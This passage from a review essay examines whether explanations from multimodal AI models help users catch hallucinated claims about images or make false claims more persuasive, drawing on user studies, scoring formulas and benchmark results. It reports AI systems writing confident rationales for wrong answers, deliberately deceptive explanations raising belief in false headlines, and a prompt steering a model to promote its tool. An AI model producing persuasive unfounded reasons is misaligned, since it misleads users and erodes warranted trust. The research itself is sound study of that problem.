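Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which suggested an exit and in some conditions marked a path to it. People who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions on the hardest mazes. The path made little difference on easy mazes, presumably because people could solve those themselves. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less, and paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. The last study adapted a psychology method that measures how much pay people will give up to avoid mental effort, and used it to estimate how much people valued different explanations.

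These studies recorded people's decisions and are the best evidence that explanations help users catch errors. However, none of them used an MLLM, and mazes are an unusually favourable case because users can trace a marked path and see for certain whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Few claims about a photograph come with such conclusive evidence. The studies also focused on over-reliance, which could fall simply because users became more suspicious of every answer, although a path that visibly works should raise their trust as much as a broken one lowers it.

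In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) generalize the same idea, arguing that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Spelling out the AI's reasoning or making the system easier to understand is not enough. They reviewed published studies of people making decisions with AI advice, without running an experiment of their own, and argued that the results were disappointing because most of the explanations did not allow verification. They also think that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any explanation, so their theory gives little support to adding explanations everywhere. The theory fits the lack of a clear pattern in the sixteen explanation conditions that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. In a task such as judging skin lesions, a person who is shown the right spot must still make the diagnosis.

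The theory risks being circular, because whenever an explanation fails to help, the theory's defenders can say that the explanation did not make verification easy enough. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure the effort of checking separately, for example by timing people, and then test whether that effort predicts which explanations work. The last maze study partly does this.

Many claims about photographs are easy to check, more like the maze than the skin lesion. Once sighted people know where to look, they can check a colour, a small count or the position of a cup on a table in a second or two. Checking the name of a building takes outside knowledge, and few people could check a claim about a chest X-ray even with the right spot outlined. The view that explanations help users catch errors is therefore most plausible for ordinary objects in images the user can see.

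### A written diagnosis

A rationale can make an answer easier to check by stating what is wrong and where. *HalluScope* presents two models, with four and eight billion parameters, that write such rationales when given an image, a question and another model's answer. The HalluScope model first copies out the answer and tags each passage it classifies as false with one of twelve error types. Its prompt includes a sample description of a bright red sports car parked near a lake, with "bright red" tagged as a colour error, "sports" as an object error and "parked near a lake" as a position error. In a variant of the prompt, the model is then told to write one to three sentences on what is wrong, why, and how to correct it.

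The type of error alone gives the user some idea of how hard it will be to check. Six types concern perception: objects, text, numbers, colours, shapes and the position of a single thing. A sighted user can check these by looking at the image. The other six are errors in comparing quantities, comparing positions, logic, calculation, background knowledge and understanding the question. A user who sees the label "calculation error" knows to redo the arithmetic with a calculator rather than look at the image again.

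The training set has 27,666 examples. Where an MLLM had answered a question correctly, Gemini-3-Pro rewrote the answer to include several kinds of error. Where the answer was wrong, Gemini-3-Pro marked the errors already there. The HalluScope models first learned to imitate these examples. They then practised by reinforcement learning, writing five attempts at each example and shifting towards those that earned a higher reward:

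reward = 0.7 × location score + 0.3 × type score

location score = (average overlap with the real errors) × exp( −(n − m)² / m )

Here m is the number of errors in the answer and n the number of passages the model tagged. Overlap is the number of words shared by a tagged passage and the matching error, divided by the number of words in either, and a missed error counts as zero. The second factor lowers the score for too many or too few tags. With four real errors, tagging four passages leaves the score unchanged, tagging five multiplies it by 0.78, and tagging six multiplies it by 0.37. The type score is the same average overlap, counting only passages tagged with the right type. Output with broken formatting scores zero.

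The reward in this formula depends on where the tags are and which types they name, not on the written explanation, so the practice stage could make the flags more accurate without making the explanations any truer. The formula is also undefined when m is zero. Because the researchers had errors inserted into the correct answers, the training examples averaged about five marked passages each, and the model probably got little practice at leaving a correct description unmarked. This matters in everyday use, where most claims are true.

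On MHALO, a benchmark for locating errors, the larger HalluScope model scored 64.0 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit for partial overlap, and the best rival, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 59.3. Most of the lead came from geometry and mathematics problems. On the two parts that deal with general images, the larger HalluScope model scored two points above the best Gemini model on one and one point below it on the other. It was also far from reliable at naming the type of error, scoring 59.6 against 53.1 for Gemini-3-Pro. Some of that shortfall may come from errors in the test's labels, since three people who checked 100 of its items judged between 76% and 80% of the labels correct.

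*HalluScope* also tests whether the diagnoses contain useful information by giving them to another model. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 733 questions and then revised its answers over four rounds of feedback.

| Feedback to Qwen3-VL-8B | Accuracy after four rounds |
|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 68.8% |
| "Your answer was incorrect, try again" | 76.8% |
| Wrong passages marked | 77.6% |
| Wrong passages marked, with error types | 79.4% |
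| Written explanations | 81.2% |

Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from simply telling the model to try again. Going from errors marked and labeled by type to written explanations added 1.8 points, or 13 questions. The older LLaVA-1.5 gained more overall, rising from 33.0% to 50.3% with full explanations.

On a separate set of image descriptions, full diagnosis cut the share of LLaVA's answers that contained a hallucination from 33.3% to 20.5%. For Qwen3-VL, the share fell only from 54.2% to 52.9%. So the explanations can carry information that flags lack, but they barely improved the newer model's descriptions. A human reader also has to decide whether the explanation is right, whereas Qwen3-VL received it as a reviewer's correction and was instructed to write a new answer.

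### Tracing a word back to the picture

Invented objects are hard to check with visual evidence because there is nothing to draw a box around. If a model reports a fence that isn't there, the user has to search the whole image to confirm its absence. It would be most helpful to highlight whatever the model mistook for a fence, but finding that requires tracing the model's behaviour. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) present a method for this, called EAGLE, in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*.

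EAGLE starts by cutting the image into regions, 64 in the main tests, that roughly follow the edges of things. The user, or a program, picks one or more words from the answer. The method then hides different parts of the image and records how the probability of those words changes. It gives each set of regions S a score:

F(S) = Σ p(word | only S visible) + Σ [ 1 − p(word | S hidden) ]

The sums run over the tokens of the chosen words. The first part is high if the regions in S alone are enough to make the model produce the words. The second is high if the model stops producing them when those regions are removed. Using both guards against choosing a region that is sufficient but redundant, because another part of the picture would have had the same effect, or one that is necessary but useless without its surroundings.

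Suppose the image in which the model called a pair of glasses red because of a nearby hoodie had just those two regions of interest. The probability of "red" might be 0.8 with only the hoodie visible and 0.1 with the hoodie hidden, so the hoodie's score is 0.8 + (1 − 0.1) = 1.7. For the glasses, the same two probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.75, which gives 0.2 + (1 − 0.75) = 0.45, so the hoodie ranks first.

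The 64 regions have too many possible combinations to test them all, so EAGLE builds up the set greedily. It picks the best single region, then the region that adds most to it, and so on until every region has a rank. This takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 trials. The heatmap's shading depends on how much the score changed as each region joined the set. The method needs no access to the model's inner layers and used 17.7 GB of memory on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 96.9 GB for one rival. But it needs the probability of a chosen word for each altered image, which many closed services don't provide, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated search is slow.

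The ranking also gives an estimate of whether a word came from the picture or from a language prior. An obvious test is to remove the whole image and see whether the word's probability falls, which is close to what Zhao and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues object that the probability can rise and then fall as parts of the image appear, so comparing only the two ends may hide the image's influence. EAGLE follows the whole curve instead. It reveals the regions one by one, in order of rank, and adds up how far the probability stands above its lowest point:

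I = Σ ( p at this step − lowest p at any step )

If a word's probability is 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 over four steps, I is 2.1. If it stays at 0.7 throughout, I is 0, and the word probably depends more on the prompt and the preceding text than on the image.

The algorithm in the paper's appendix instead adds up the distance below the highest point. A flat curve still scores 0, but the first word now scores 0.7. A word whose curve runs 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 scores 0.7 by the main formula and 2.1 by the appendix. The two versions can rank the same words in opposite orders, so a developer would have to find out which one the code uses before showing the score to anyone.

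A high score also doesn't mean the word is true. "Red" depended heavily on the image, but on the wrong part of it. The useful signals for a user are a low score on a specific visual claim, which suggests a guess, and a heatmap on the wrong object, which suggests a mix-up.

Chen and colleagues checked EAGLE's heatmaps against human outlines of objects named in captions. The hottest point fell inside the object's outline 74% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 60% for the best competing method on each model. They then searched for the smallest part of the image they could hide to correct each wrong answer to questions such as "Is there a snowboard in the image?" Hiding at most a tenth of the regions corrected between 74% and 80% of the errors. In one case, LLaVA-1.5 had wrongly detected a snowboard, and the search traced the error to a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5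 had failed to detect a spoon partly under a fork, but detected it once the head of the fork was hidden.

An outline around the surfboard, with the note "The model may have taken this for a snowboard", would let a doubtful user check one object instead of searching the whole scene. But the researchers already knew that each answer was wrong, and they told the method which answer to aim for. An app would have neither piece of information. The test also covered only errors, so it doesn't show how often hiding a small region would overturn a correct answer. If that happened often, outlines produced this way would cast as much doubt on true claims as on false ones.

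### What people made of such explanations

The maze studies recorded what people decided. Research on explanations for images has mostly asked people what they think of the explanations.

*HalluScope* had three annotators rate 50 of its explanations from 1 to 5. The overall average was 3.89, with 4.61 for basing the reasoning on the image, 3.67 for identifying the cause of the error and 3.38 for giving useful guidance on correcting it. The lowest score is for the quality that matters most to someone trying to fix a mistake. Annotators also agreed less than the reported figures suggest, because ratings one point apart counted as agreeing. On the cause of the error, pairs of annotators agreed 70.7% of the time by this standard, while uniformly random ratings would agree 52% of the time.

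The ratings for cause can't show that an explanation is faithful either. HalluScope has access only to the image and the finished answer, and neither it nor the annotators could directly observe the workings of the model that wrote the answer. A sentence such as "the model mistook a reflection for a second dog" is therefore a guess, and an annotator can judge only whether it is reasonable. The sample also came from a benchmark whose answers contain 4.6 marked errors on average, so it was poorly suited to finding convincing explanations of errors that don't exist. VBackChecker's record suggests that a detector can report many nonexistent errors.

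*Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025) includes a study of visual evidence with more participants. The researchers trained the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL to attach a pair of coordinates to each reasoning step, so that a step about a chair also points to a place in the image. The training rewarded correct final answers and valid coordinates, but did not directly reward pointing to the right thing.

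For the human evaluation, the researchers took 80 samples of the model's reasoning about real photographs, split them into sentences, and replaced each pair of coordinates with a blue circle drawn on the picture. They left out sentences that made no sense without the rest of the reasoning. Participants judged whether the circle overlapped with the thing described, then rated from 1 to 5 how much it helped them understand what the sentence referred to. Participants judged 72.8% of the circles correct, not counting "unsure" answers, but the test was generous because any overlap was enough.

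The average helpfulness rating was 3.35. Correct circles averaged 3.81 (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 4.10), and wrong ones averaged 2.26 (1.57 to 2.94). The paper reports 20 participants for the first question and 10 for the second. The difference in ratings is large enough to take seriously even with so few people.

Among studies of model-made evidence on photographs, this result is the most encouraging for the view that explanations help users catch errors. Participants did not accept every circle as proof, and they found misplaced ones unhelpful. However, they had just answered a question about whether the circle was in the right place, and someone skimming a description on a phone gets no such prompt. Participants also judged for themselves which circles were correct, so the difference in helpfulness partly shows that people who thought a circle was wrong also said it didn't help.

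Participants also did not have to decide whether the sentence was true. If the model wrote that the chair at the circle is closer to the door than the table is, a participant could confirm that the circle was on the chair and give it a 5, even if the table was closer. Sarch and colleagues warn that users may trust a model too much when its reasoning looks plausible but is wrong.

A heatmap can also highlight the wrong object, an error that rating its neatness would not reveal. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) studied heatmaps meant to show where a given word appears in an image. They used models such as CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into vectors and places matching pairs close together. When given the word "cat" and a photograph of a dog, many heatmap methods highlight the dog.

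The reason is that the vectors for related words overlap. Across all pairs of 1,000 object categories, the average similarity was 0.59 on a scale where 0 means unrelated, and no pair reached 0. If a heatmap method responds to the word's vector in a linear way, which holds exactly for some methods and roughly for others, then for a picture containing only a dog

heatmap("cat") = similarity(cat, dog) × heatmap("dog") + the part specific to "cat"

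With a similarity of 0.6, the first term is a copy of the dog's heatmap at 60% strength. The researchers' remedy, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, removes the shared part before drawing the heatmap. It starts with the vector for "cat" and a list of possible distractors, finds the distractor most similar to the vector, subtracts what the two share, and repeats the process with what remains. The final vector has zero similarity to every distractor the method selected, so the dog no longer contributes, provided "dog" was on the list.

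Bilgiç and colleagues say that this makes interpreting heatmaps more reliable, and their evidence includes a user study. The models involved match images with text or generate images rather than write descriptions, so the benefit may not carry over to MLLMs.

A more accurate heatmap also won't necessarily help a user catch a false claim. Suppose a description falsely mentions a cat and the uncorrected heatmap highlights a dog. A sighted user who looks closely would notice the error, but one who only glances at the highlighted area may take it as confirmation. The corrected heatmap would ideally highlight almost nothing, but a user might well read a blank heatmap as a fault in the app. Finding out which version works better would require recording which claims people accept with each.

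None of these ratings shows that users accept fewer false claims. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could show people descriptions of ordinary photographs, with either flags alone or flags and HalluScope's explanations, and count how many true and false claims people accept in each condition. The descriptions would include true claims, real errors and false alarms in realistic proportions. If the cost-and-benefit account is right, the explanations should help most in cluttered scenes, where users would otherwise have to search, and hardly at all in simple ones, such as a photograph of a single chair.

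## The case that explanations make false claims more convincing

An explanation helps in this way only if the user looks at the chair. Someone who reads that "the chair nearest the window is brown" may believe it without looking, because such a specific sentence sounds as if somebody has already checked. But a model that described a red chair could write an equally specific sentence to support that claim. Researchers who think explanations do harm start from this problem. The model that made the error also writes the rationale, so it gives fluent reasons for true and false claims alike, which makes users more likely to believe both.

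Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. A convincing reason is evidence for a claim only if true claims come with convincing reasons more often than false ones do:

odds that the claim is true, given a convincing reason = odds beforehand × (share of true claims with a convincing reason ÷ share of false claims with one)

Suppose that 90% of a model's claims are true, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that the model gives a convincing reason for 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones. A convincing reason then raises the odds that a claim is true to 9.5 to 1, and the probability from 90% to 90.5%. But a user who thinks true claims are five times as likely as false ones to come with a convincing reason will be 97.8% sure the claim is true. An unconvincing reason is more informative, since it lowers the probability to 81.8%. Explanations can therefore help users find errors when the reasons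 are unconvincing, but in this example only one false claim in ten comes with an unconvincing reason.

A rationale can make checking quicker, but a persuasive one can also make an error seem so unlikely that the user doesn't check.

### Why false claims come with good reasons

Language models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be right, yet their explanations sound confident even when that likelihood is low. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest two possible causes but tested neither. First, people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so models trained on human preferences learn to write them whether or not the answer warrants one. Second, models write one token at a time. After stating an answer, a model continues with words that fit it, and these are usually reasons in the answer's favour.

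MLLMs write their answers in the same way. If a model has already claimed that there is a fence behind the benches, it is more likely to continue with "wooden" or "waist-high" than with "although no fence is visible". A rationale also starts from the same image vectors as the claim, so if the connector has blurred an 8, the model has no clearer version of the digit to use when it explains its answer.

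### A system that could not see colour

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test with images in *The Illusion of Competence*. They gave question-answering systems greyscale versions of some pictures, while participants saw every picture in colour and did not know about the change. The researchers expected that when an answer depended on colour, the system's explanation would reveal that the system could not see colour.

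The researchers used three small systems built to give a reason with each answer. One of them, NLX-GPT, combines an image encoder with a reduced version of GPT-2, so it is far weaker than a current MLLM. Half of the 128 test items used everyday photographs, and half used computer-generated scenes of coloured solids. The researchers kept only questions that a system answered correctly when the image was in colour and wrongly when it was in greyscale, so they could attribute each error to the missing colour.

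Of the 160 participants, 80 saw only the answers and 80 also saw the rationales. Each person judged 32 items, first saying whether the answer was correct and then rating from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the system recognises colours, shapes and materials, understands the scene, and is competent overall. The table averages the published means over the four combinations of system and picture type.

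| Rated ability | Greyscale, answer only | Greyscale, with rationale | Colour, answer only | Colour, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| Shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| Materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | 4.32 | 4.38 |
| Scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 | 4.48 | 4.29 |

When the systems were wrong, rationales raised every rating, including the one for colour. Some of the increase may be deserved, because the systems had lost only colour, and a rationale that correctly mentions a metal sphere is fair evidence that the system can recognise shapes and materials. The higher rating for colour, however, is clearly a mistake.

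Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations generally raise a system's perceived competence, regardless of how well it performs. Their figures suggest that this happened only for the defective systems, which is arguably worse. When the systems were right, explanations slightly lowered the competence rating, mainly because one system explained its answers poorly. The gap in rated competence between the working and the defective systems therefore shrank from 2.77 points to 2.25.

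The rationales hid the defect because the systems guessed the colours. When asked what season a photograph showed, NLX-GPT answered "summer" for the colour version, explaining that the grass was green and the trees cast shadows. For the greyscale version it answered "fall", explaining that the trees were green and the grass was dry. The greyscale image contained no green, but trees are usually green. Of the 64 questions about the computer-generated scenes, 59 contained a colour word, so the question often supplied the colour. One asked about large yellow objects, and the rationale mentioned a large yellow cylinder. A faithful rationale would have included a statement that the colour was missing, but the systems had learned to explain from full-colour pictures, which did not require one.

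Participants accepted only 7.7% of the wrong answers without rationales and 6.7% of those with them, a difference well within chance. They also noticed that the rationales didn't match the pictures, rating their consistency with the image between 1.5 and 2.0 out of 5. Yet they rated the systems as more able when they gave rationales. The study is therefore good evidence that rationales can make people overrate a system's ability, but it provides no evidence that they make people believe false claims that are easy to check.

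A user who overrates a system could still be misled later by a claim that is harder to check. The experiment did not test this. Each participant also saw a mixture of systems, so nobody could learn one system's weaknesses as a regular user might.

### Confident but no better at judging

The other experiments on false answers used only text, mostly with models from 2022 to 2024. Participants had no picture to consult and usually knew little about the subject, so the results apply better to claims a user can't check than to claims they can check by looking at a picture, such as the colour of a chair.

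Steyvers and colleagues showed people a question and a language model's explained answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, the probability it assigned internally to its answer. They used AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for detectors, to measure how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. If a person gives two right answers 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones 80% and 60%, the right answer has the higher estimate in three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.75.

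| Model and task | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Under the bell-curve model, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, and 0.75 to a d′ of about 1. The models therefore had useful information about their own errors that their explanations did not include. The comparison probably makes the models look slightly better than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, whereas a model in ordinary use may be highly confident about nearly everything.

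The first experiment also had no group that saw the answers alone. People judged poorly with explanations, but the experiment cannot show whether they would have judged better without them.

A second experiment comes closer to answering that. The researchers had each model write that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident after short explanations than after none, and most confident after long ones. This change in response bias came with no apparent improvement in discrimination. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

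Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the cases in which the stated certainty ("sure" or "not sure") matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people separated right from wrong answers better than they had with the models' ordinary explanations. However, the researchers selected these cases afterwards and did not run a new experiment. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions also did not become more accurate, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

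### When the explanation is wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with evidence that people could read for themselves. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search program, and the third saw a verdict and a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The fourth saw explanations for both sides, and the fifth saw both passages and an explanation.

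ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly overall, when the verdict was right, and when it was wrong.

| Shown with the claim | All claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, the explanations were as useful as the passages, and people needed about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with explanations did worse than people with no help. They also spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, which suggests that nothing in the wrong ones made them pause. When asked how they had decided, many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about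 the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

Compared with no help, an explanation raised accuracy by 26 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong, so explanations raise overall accuracy if more than 35% of them are right. Rationales for the claims in an image description would easily exceed that threshold, because most of the claims are true, but they could still make the few errors harder to catch. Rationales for flags are less likely to help, because at a realistic rate of false claims, only 15% to 36% of the flags from the real detectors in the earlier table would be right. The effects may be quite different for someone who can look at the picture, but designers can't assume that explaining a flag is harmless.

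The study has an important gap, though, because every explanation contained a verdict and no group saw the verdict alone. People may have followed ChatGPT's wrong verdicts regardless of the reasons it gave.

### Separating the reasons from the answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) filled this gap with a larger experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, along with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The researchers prepared the material with ChatGPT and Perplexity. The last two columns of the table give discrimination and response bias, calculated from the published rates.

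| Shown with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d′ values arise because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had got right, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. The relevant comparison is between the rows.

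Adding an explanation made users more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. This was mostly a shift in response bias, and users became at best slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a user avoided a wrong answer fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. This 4.6-point drop is modest and much smaller than the 14-point drop in the experiment by Si and colleagues, so a good part of that larger drop may have come from the verdict.

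The ratings support the argument's premise more strongly. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Explained answers averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong, so a convincing justification gave almost no information about whether the answer was right. Explanations also made people less curious. People said they would probably ask a follow-up question after 65.3% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation, but after only 27.6% of those that came with one. If MLLM users react the same way, an explanation will often stop them from asking the questions that might have uncovered the error.

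In interviews before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues also found that nine of 16 ChatGPT users believed its explanations described more or less faithfully how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea. Ordinary users may therefore mistake an explanation for a record of how the model worked, when it is only more text the model generated.

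The most extreme test used explanations deliberately written to support the wrong answer. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate true and false news headlines before and after feedback from an AI system. Some saw only a label, "this is true" or "this is false", and others saw a label with reasons. False explanations raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than wrong labels alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations.

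Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) described the method in an earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because…" for false headlines. An MLLM that explains its own hallucination does much the same, even if nobody intends to deceive, since it also completes a "because" after a false statement. In one case, a false headline announced a Planned Parenthood event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation said only that the organisation had announced no such thing, while the false one described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. True denials may often be at this disadvantage, because a model that invents a fence can describe it, while a correct explanation can include little more than the fact that there is no fence.

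There are reasons to discount the result somewhat. The researchers filtered the explanations for quality, so it shows the effect of high-quality false explanations rather than typical ones. Part of the advantage over honest explanations may also come from measuring changes in belief, because someone who already rates a headline correctly has more room to move away from the truth than towards it. The 2025 results cover only the headlines, but the earlier version also included trivia questions, and at least one was mislabelled. The statement "the black box in a plane is black" was marked true, and an explanation correctly saying that the box is bright orange was marked deceptive.

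### What higher trust is worth

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, August 2026) tested explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer MLLM. It explained charts and heatmaps that show what influenced another AI system's prediction, in seven settings such as credit risk and bicycle rentals. Each of the 128 participants saw every image with and without the written explanation. On five-point scales, the explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with GPT-4o and 63 people had similar results.

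Almost all of the rise in trust went along with the rise in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues point out that people may have understood the images better or only thought they did, and the data fit both. The researchers did not test comprehension or ask anyone to find an error.

Two details support the less favourable interpretation. People spent only about 5% longer on pages with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance, even though one explanation, for a heatmap of a circuit board, was about 200 words long. Either the text saved them time on the images or many of them barely read it. The circuit board explanation also ended with the statement that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The prompt included an instruction to mention such improvements where possible, so some of the added trust may have come from promoting the heatmaps rather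 than explaining them.

Whether higher trust is good depends on how reliable the model is and how much harm an error does. Suppose a rationale makes a user 10 percentage points more likely to accept any claim, true or false. At GPT-5's error rate of 6.5% per sentence, 1,000 sentences contain 935 true ones and 65 false ones, so the user would accept about 94 more true sentences and six or seven more false ones. The user would be better off unless believing a false sentence does more than about 14 times as much harm as doubting a true one. The extra trust seems acceptable for a holiday photograph, but it could be dangerous for the dose on a medicine label. With an assistant that is wrong half the time, like Theta, the user would accept as many additional false sentences as true ones.

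A rise in trust could correct a user's excessive suspicion, or it could make a credulous user more credulous. Researchers who measure only trust can't tell which happened, and an app developer who treats higher trust as success may end up choosing the most persuasive explanations.

### Reasons and evidence

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong kind of explanation. The experiments gave reasons for an answer, which readers had to take largely on trust, whereas the case for explanations depends on evidence that users can check themselves, such as a box around a chair. On this view, the results are much what Fok and Weld would have predicted.

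Some of the results fit this reply well. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so participants told the two apart better. People given Wikipedia passages handled ChatGPT's errors better than people given its explanations. In *The Illusion of Competence*, participants who could see the picture accepted hardly any wrong answers, with or without a rationale.

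People also noticed some bad reasons. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and these were not assigned at random, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. But Danry and colleagues also found that people considered false explanations less credible when the reasons did not support the conclusion.

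Another remedy is to show people both sides. When Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue for and against each claim, people followed its errors less often. Sometimes the weaker argument had an obvious flaw. For example, ChatGPT argued against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that it has 14, which supports the claim. But people were no more accurate with the two arguments than with the Wikipedia passages, and adding an explanation to the passages did not improve accuracy.

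The reply only partly defends explanations written in sentences, which MLLMs produce by default. Contradictions expose only careless errors, and better models will presumably make fewer of those. Some researchers would therefore score each explanation for quality and withhold the bad ones. Sources help only if people use them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, even though the links led to real and mostly relevant pages. Someone who doesn't click may still take the presence of a link as a sign of quality, as several participants said they did.

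Sighted users can check an image description more easily than a factual answer because the picture is already on the screen, although a clinician may need far more than a glance at a scan to check a written explanation of it. A rationale can help users check a description by pointing to a specific part of the picture, as "the chair nearest the window is brown" does. "The chair is red, in keeping with the warm style of the room" gives them nothing to look for, and a model could write it about a chair of any colour.

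## The case for checking an explanation before showing it

For someone who cannot see the image, "the chair nearest the window is brown" is as hard to check as a remark about the style of the room. They can only judge how convincing each sentence sounds. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using other models to check the explanation. The user still sees the explanation, but with a score for how well it matches the image and how well it supports the answer over the alternatives. The researchers also tested the scores on people who had to judge answers about images they could not see. They presented a revised version of the paper at ACL, a conference on language processing, in July 2026.

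### Two scores for one rationale

The main example is a photograph with the question "What period of the day does this photo reflect?" and four options: dawn, morning, noon and afternoon. An MLLM wrongly answers "noon". Its rationale mentions a clock on the side of a building and claims that the lighting and shadows suggest the sun is at its peak. The clock is in the photograph, but the shadows don't suggest a midday sun.

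Visual Fidelity is the share of these details that a second model can confirm. A language model reads the question, answer and rationale, and writes yes-or-no questions about the visual details, worded so that "yes" always confirms the detail. A verifier, an MLLM with access to the image, then answers each question in one word. GPT-4o does both jobs by default.

Visual Fidelity = questions answered "yes" ÷ all questions

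The verifier confirms one of the two details in the noon rationale, so the score is 0.50. Detectors such as FaithScore check descriptions in a similar way, but here the prompt excludes questions that test the answer itself, so the verifier never checks whether it is noon. The score is therefore an indirect sign that the answer is right, and it is useful only if a model that misreads a picture also tends to get the supporting details wrong.

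A rationale can also describe the picture correctly but omit the detail that settles the question, which here is the time on the clock. Contrastiveness is meant to detect this by measuring whether the rationale rules out the other options, as it should if it contains the decisive detail. A language model first blanks out every mention of the options in the rationale, so that the word "noon" cannot give the answer away. It then turns each option into a statement, such as "The photo reflects noon." An entailment model estimates whether the blanked rationale implies each statement.

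Contrastiveness = P(rationale implies the chosen answer) ÷ Σ P(rationale implies option)

The sum runs over all the options, including the chosen one. The entailment model gives 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon, and 0.01 each for morning and dawn. It scores each statement separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. Contrastiveness is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.57, because the rationale fits an afternoon nearly as well. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.285, which should make a user hesitate. Three earlier scores, designed for text alone, would have reassured the user, because they gave the rationale 0.98 for supporting its answer, 1.00 for adding information and 0.88 for agreeing with common sense.

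The entailment model does not receive the image, so an invented detail in the rationale, such as both of the clock's hands pointing to twelve, would probably have raised Contrastiveness. Only Visual Fidelity could have detected the error. The product of the two scores is useful because it is low whenever either score is low.

Contrastiveness can also be badly wrong about simple claims such as an object's colour, because there is often no evidence for a colour apart from the colour itself. Someone photographed a pair of pants and asked what colour they were. LLaVA correctly answered "pink" and explained that the man was wearing pink pajamas, an unusual choice for a casual setting. With "pink" blanked out, nothing in that explanation favours pink over blue, red or green. Visual Fidelity was 1.00 but Contrastiveness was 0.073, so multiplying them gives a low score that would lead the user to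 doubt a correct answer.

He and colleagues had the models answer these questions first, then showed them their own answers and asked for the reasoning. A high score on either measure therefore means that the rationale is sound, but not that it is faithful, since the model may not have relied on it to reach its answer.

### How well the scores track correct answers

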